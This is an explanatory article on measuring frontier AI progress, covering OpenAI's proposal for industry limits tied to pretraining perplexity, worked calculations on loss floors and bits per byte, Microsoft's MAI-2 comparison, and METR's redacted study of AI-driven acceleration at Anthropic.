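The next table applies this formula with three assumed floors and b = 0.154, the value from Hoffmann's published fit. That fit used ordinary text, so the results for code are only an illustration.

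| Assumed floor E | Growth in effective compute from 0.91 to 0.76 | Further growth needed to reach 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 0.4 | 9.7-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 0.6 | 74-fold | 42-fold |

With no floor, the whole improvement since GPT-4 equals less than the fourfold increase in effective compute that was Anthropic's old trigger. With a floor of 0.6, the same improvement would have set off the trigger three times. The forecast for the next level varies just as much. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, OpenAI would need about three months to go from 0.76 to 0.69 with no floor, and nearly 17 months with a floor of 0.6.

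OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing the training compute and loss of smaller models that share one recipe. It fitted such a floor when it forecast GPT-4's loss, but the new figures don't include compute.

### A shared limit for developers

Pachocki proposes that all leading developers report the measure and agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not pass the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that check a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour.

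A limit on loss would account for gains in efficiency, which a limit on training compute would not. If a developer finds a method ten times as efficient, its model can become much more capable without more compute, but its loss will still fall. For this reason, a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, considers perplexity a better basis for pacing development.

The proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how developers would measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters. It also gives no first limit or date.

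A developer that had reached such a limit could still improve its model through post-training, for example with reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning in a chain of thought greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity, and Mowshowitz says the measure therefore misses "at least half the picture." Pachocki may mean to cover this by referring to "other measurements," but the post doesn't list any.

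### Does lower loss mean a better model?

Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. The case for tracking it is that new abilities have appeared as it fell. But the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the graph by pointing out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz adds that the jump in mathematics could have had other causes, since nearly everything about the models was improving at once. Loss predicts capability well within one recipe, but OpenAI's series covers several recipes.

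PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports another objection, from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low perplexity doesn't prove a model is accurate. The article doesn't name its source, which is probably *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026). That paper dates from January, ten months before Pachocki's post, so it isn't a reply to the post.

A made-up test of ten yes-or-no questions shows how loss and accuracy can diverge. Each model picks the answer it gives the higher probability.

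| | Cautious model | Confident model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 9 | 7 |
| Probability of the right answer on those | 55% | 99% |
| Probability of the right answer on the others | 45% | 40% |
| Average loss | 0.62 | 0.28 |

The confident model's loss is less than half the cautious model's, but it makes three times as many mistakes. Its high confidence on seven questions lowers its loss far more than its errors on the other three raise it. Loss on code has another problem, because many tokens are brackets or repeated names, which provide little evidence of whether a program works. These examples show that loss can be misleading, but not how often it is among large base models, where lower loss has usually come with greater ability.

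The graph may also be partly misleading. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries its shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and he notes that OpenAI admits the held-out data set is small. Random noise is unlikely to explain a sustained trend, since all the models are tested on the same text, but a small sample of one company's code could easily favour models trained on similar code.

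A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also distort the graph. OpenAI introduced a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary in GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually means longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If the new tokens were 5% longer, GPT-4's 0.91 would correspond to about 0.96 with the new tokenizer. The flat stretch after GPT-4 would then hide a real improvement of about 0.05, more than half the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The tokenizer change wouldn't explain the fall in 2026, provided OpenAI kept the newer tokenizer throughout.

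### Comparing developers by loss

Microsoft was the first other company to report such a result. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's code and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, said this was about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. MAI-2 Base uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's model, so the two companies' losses are directly comparable.

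Most developers have their own tokenizers, and their losses per token aren't comparable even on the same text. Suleyman suggests using bits per byte, which is the loss divided by the amount of text it covers. A byte is a unit of storage that holds one ordinary English letter or symbol. To convert, divide the loss by ln 2, or 0.693, to turn natural logarithms into bits, then divide by the average number of bytes per token:

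bits per byte = L/(0.693 × bytes per token)

For MAI-2 Base, 0.819/0.693 is 1.18 bits per token. If a token averages four bytes, that is about 0.30 bits per byte.

Suppose a rival model has a loss of 0.95 per token on the same code, and its tokens average five bytes. That is 1.37 bits per token, or 0.27 bits per byte. The rival predicts the code better despite its higher loss per token, because it needs fewer bits to encode the same file.

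This conversion fixes the units but can't remove the effect of training data. A developer that trains mostly on code will do well on OpenAI's test even if its model is worse at history, medicine or everyday conversation. Lourie and colleagues saw the same effect when they measured loss on code instead of web text. A shared limit based on code could also encourage developers to train on less code to keep their models above the limit on paper.

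Testing on several kinds of text, such as code, scientific papers, news and fiction, would help. The texts would have to be private so that developers couldn't train on them, and every developer would need to let others test its models on text it had never seen. Pachocki thinks developers can find measures that carry over between companies. Mowshowitz suggests that, in the meantime, the most useful information is how loss changes from one model to the next within each company.

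To tell which company uses compute better, an analyst needs each model's training compute as well as a fair comparison of losses. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft trained its model on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days. If each chip has a maximum speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and ran at 40% of it, the chips would have done about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

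The estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is probably too high. The model is a mixture of experts with 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active for each token. Using that much compute would mean training on about 110 trillion tokens, according to the 6ND formula, which is six times the 18 trillion reported for Qwen 2.5. Training on 20 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its loss was 0.91. If Microsoft used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the extra compute could explain the whole improvement to 0.819, as long as the loss floor is close to zero. If it used 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of GPT-4's compute, better methods and data must explain all of the improvement. The hardware figures alone therefore don't show how much more efficient Microsoft's recipe is than OpenAI's was in 2022.

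Microsoft says that its model's pretraining was 4 to 12 times as efficient as that of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, measured in FLOP, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*. That advantage equals 10 to 19 months of growth in frontier training compute. The range may be so wide because the multiplier depends on the test or on the level of performance at which Microsoft compares the models.

### METR's study of Anthropic

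Anthropic hasn't published a loss series, but it gave METR access to much more information than OpenAI has released. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, records of how efficiency had improved in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

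The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary. Anthropic looks for an acceleration by comparing the slopes of two joined lines, as Ho and colleagues did.

METR found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

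Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, known only as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that with released models alone, an analyst could still argue that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept growing at the old rate.

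METR says that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Fitting two lines can also produce a false acceleration, as Ho and colleagues showed with artificial data. METR's interval excludes a factor of 1, but such an interval is too narrow if analysts choose the date of the break after seeing the data.

### What caused the acceleration

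METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute may still be contributing, but its growth didn't speed up, so something else must explain the change. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The 80% refers only to the extra speed. Suppose Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year, half of it from growth in training compute, and now makes 1.9 units. Compute still contributes 0.5 units, or 26% of the total. AI assistance contributes 80% of the additional 0.9 units, or 0.72, which is 38% of the total. The remaining 36% comes from people's own research and other causes.

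Redwood Research estimates that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. If capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, progress at 1.9 times the old rate requires growth of 15^1.9, or about 170-fold. With training compute still growing fivefold, methods would have to become 34 times as efficient each year, compared with 3 times before. The ends of METR's interval imply 12-fold and 390-fold gains. Training efficiency is unlikely to improve that much. Anthropic's index, like Epoch's, also includes gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so better use of training compute is unlikely to explain the whole acceleration.

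The evidence for AI's share is mostly indirect. In informal polls on Slack, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor. If researchers spend half of a project waiting for experiments to run, doing the other half 12 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast.

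METR had already criticised Anthropic's surveys in its May 2026 review of the company's February risk report, where it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It recommended a bigger sample and more detailed answer options, and noted that AI could speed up research considerably before automating it completely.

Some of the acceleration also came too early for AI assistance to explain much of it. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic credited the gains of Claude Mythos Preview to human research. AI still works mainly as an assistant at Anthropic, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

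OpenAI attributes less of its 2026 gains to AI. The two companies may really differ, but the explanations also cover different measures. Pachocki was explaining a fall in pretraining loss, while METR was explaining a rise in benchmark scores, which includes the effects of everything done after pretraining.

METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. It also warns that Anthropic's index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so progress on less clearly defined work may be slower.

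### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which could redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its conclusions and say that they depended on redacted material. Much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks is ideal.

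Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what drove the acceleration would help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

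METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its policy.

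McCandlish said on November 5 that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands relative to that policy. Its recent stock listing may complicate any release of loss figures. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic is in a legally restricted quiet period until December 14, and that investors could ask why a newly published figure wasn't in the listing documents.
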